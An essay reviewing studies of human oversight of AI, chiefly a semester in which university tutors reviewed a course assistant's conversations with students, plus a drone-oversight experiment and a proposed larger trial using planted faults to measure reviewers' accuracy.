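The tutors' semester was a longer test of these ideas in a real job. One researcher attended the tutors' weekly meetings. The team also ran workshops after six and 12 weeks and gave out four questionnaires. None of the researchers taught the course, which probably made it easier for the tutors to complain.

Students had 2,493 interactions with the assistant during the semester. If each was a separate conversation and no two tutors chose the same one, the minimum of five reviews per tutor per week would have covered 480 of them, or 19%, in 12 weeks. The workload was manageable and the tutors could largely decide how to do the reviews, so they had few complaints about how tolerable the work was or how much autonomy they had.

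The tutors complained that the work was repetitive, tiring, boring and "like a chore". They also could not tell whether their comments had any effect. The lecturer wanted to check the quality of their feedback before letting it change what students saw, so for the first two months it changed nothing. This was a reasonable precaution, but it took away much of the tutors' reason to make the effort. One tutor who did expect to have an effect described correcting the assistant as "a dopamine hit".

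The complaint closest to occupational identity came from a tutor who said that reviewing "didn't feel like it was the job of a tutor". This tutor saw the job as helping students and found reviewing "time-consuming for the wrong reasons". Another tutor found that reading the conversations helped them reflect on their own teaching. Although some tutors did not see this extra duty as theirs, all eight still taught tutorials and graded exercises, so they had not lost their old work as the dosimetrists and loan consultants had.

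### Six changes

In week nine, the researchers introduced five new features and a revised version of the assistant.

| Change | Meant to improve | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Filter for choosing conversations, for example by length | Stimulation, autonomy, tolerability | Tutors liked choosing more interesting conversations but still found the work repetitive |
| Saving conversations for later | Autonomy, tolerability | Tutors said little about it, but one saved cases to discuss with colleagues |
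| Inbox with comments on tutors' feedback | Mastery | Tutors valued it but wanted comments more often |
| Page for sharing conversations with other tutors | Connection | Tutors described a sense of community and wanted to include students |
| Messages to students | Connection | Students could not reply, and tutors mainly used it to correct specific problems |
| Revised instructions for the assistant, based on tutors' feedback | Stimulation, mastery | The assistant was told to explain less and give away less in its hints, but tutors still doubted their continuing influence |

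Ratings of mastery rose for seven of the eight tutors and stayed the same for the other. However, the questionnaire measured mastery by asking whether tutors received feedback and had clear goals. Tutors who had just received a lot of feedback should score higher, even if they were no better at spotting bad answers.

Only one tutor rated the task as offering more connection than before, and some rated it lower, although tutors had praised the sharing page in the workshop. The researchers suggest that the page made tutors notice how little connection the task offered. This may be true of connection with students, but tutors had already been sharing anonymised conversations through private channels, so they knew without the page that they wanted contact with each other.

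The wording of the questionnaire could also explain the change. The questionnaire measured connection with two statements, one about getting to know others and one about whether the results of the work significantly affect other people's lives. A tutor who felt closer to colleagues but had come to doubt that reviewing helped students could give a lower score overall. With only eight people and two statements, the change could also be due to chance.

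The popular filter for unusual conversations may have affected which faults the tutors found. Suppose 20 of 100 conversations are unusual and four of those contain a fault, while eight of the 80 routine ones do. A tutor with time to read 20 will see four faults by choosing the unusual ones, but an average of 2.4 by choosing at random. If every tutor reads only the unusual ones, however, nobody will see the eight faults in routine conversations. A mix of chosen and random conversations would keep most of the variety and cover routine conversations too.

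### What a better screen cannot fix

Faas and colleagues conclude that an interface cannot make up for feedback that does not affect the system's behaviour. A better screen can show reviewers how their feedback changed the assistant, but only if it did change it. The tutors' feedback led to only one revision all semester, so there was little to show them, and they had very little of what Sterz and colleagues call causal power.

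This argument is convincing, but the study did not test the remedy, an assistant that changes every week in response to the tutors' comments. It is unclear whether the tutors would then have found the work meaningful or reviewed the assistant more carefully.

The tutors also lacked an agreed standard. One noticed a problem in one conversation and then saw "the opposite" as a problem in another. Two good tutors could disagree about whether an assistant should give a struggling student a full explanation or a small hint, and a page for discussing cases would not establish which approach the course required. The researchers argue that someone responsible for the assistant has to decide; otherwise, the decision falls to whichever tutor opens the conversation.

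Without a standard, it is also impossible to say how well the tutors did. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose using signal detection theory to study how well overseers detect inaccurate and unfair outputs. They point out that to study unfairness, researchers must first choose what counts as fair. To assess the tutors, researchers would likewise have to choose what counts as good teaching.

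Several tutors enjoyed learning from the conversations, and a designer might want to encourage this because it makes the work more rewarding without changing the assistant. The researchers warn that it could also make tutors less independent. A tutor who learns from the assistant how to explain a concept may stop noticing when that explanation is poor.

### What the study measured

The study did not measure how accurate the tutors' reviews were. It does not report how many faults the assistant had, what share of them the tutors caught, or how many sound answers the tutors criticised. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines effective oversight as oversight that makes harm less likely or less severe. By that definition, nobody knows whether the new interface made the tutors' oversight more effective.

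Even the findings on morale are tentative. The study had no control group, and the tutors had only about three weeks with the new features, near the end of a semester when their own studies were becoming more demanding. The researchers introduced all six changes at once. They also sorted the tutors' comments using the five characteristics that had guided their design, which could have made them less likely to notice problems those characteristics didn't cover, such as low esteem. They treat the questionnaires as supporting evidence and do not claim that the results apply to overseers in general. The stakes were also low, since a poor hint about statistics does much less harm than failing to notice a pedestrian.

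An earlier experiment did measure performance. In *Give Me a Choice* (Faas, Bergs and colleagues, 2024), 274 people watched videos of a simulated delivery drone and had seven seconds to choose an action when it had a problem. Software let them select one, two, four or all six of the actions on the screen. In the nine rounds that counted, the right action was always available, so people with only one option saved more drones. But they felt less autonomous and found the task less meaningful than most of the other participants, and these differences grew over the session.

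Among people who had a choice, each extra point of perceived autonomy on a seven-point scale was associated with about five percentage points higher accuracy. People who found the task more meaningful or enjoyable were slower, by roughly a tenth of a second per point, and no more accurate. This counts against the theory that meaningful work produces better oversight, although a session of about 40 minutes may be too short for motivation to matter.

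The result for autonomy is also ambiguous. Participants learned after each round whether they had saved the drone, and one of the two autonomy statements concerned their ability to make decisions about preventing crashes. People who kept succeeding had good reason to agree with that statement, so feeling autonomous may have been a result of good performance rather than its cause.

### A trial of better work

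A larger trial with tutors could test whether better work improves oversight. Suppose 400 tutors at several universities each review five conversations a week for 12 weeks. Researchers choose the conversations and plant a fault in one out of ten, such as a wrong formula or a hint that gives away the answer. They add these conversations directly to the review logs, so no student sees them. All tutors have the same pay, time and written standard for judging the assistant.

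The trial would randomly vary the tutors' influence over the assistant and how their reviewing work was described to them. Half of the tutors would see their feedback change the assistant every week. The rest would see the same changes but know that other people's feedback had produced them. Both groups would have the same information about the assistant and differ only in their influence over it. To test occupational identity separately from influence, half of each group would receive contracts and introductions that presented reviewing as part of teaching, and the other half would receive ones that presented it as software quality control.

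The main results would be the tutors' hit rates on planted faults and their false-alarm rates. Experts who did not know which group each tutor was in would check the tutors' criticisms, because some conversations would contain faults that nobody had planted.

Each tutor would see only six planted faults, so each additional miss would lower their hit rate by 17 percentage points. Airports have a similar problem when they test screeners by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of luggage. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends combining a large amount of data and using many representative threats.

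The trial could instead compare whole groups. If better work raised the hit rate from 60% to 70%, a trial with four tutors in each group would have only about a one-in-nine chance of finding a statistically significant difference. With 200 tutors in each group, the chance would be about 95%, even if differences in skill between tutors halved the effective sample size.

The researchers should also record who agrees to review again the following semester. If giving tutors influence or a teaching role made them more willing to return but no better at finding faults, a university might still do it to keep experienced reviewers, but it would need another way to catch the faults they miss.
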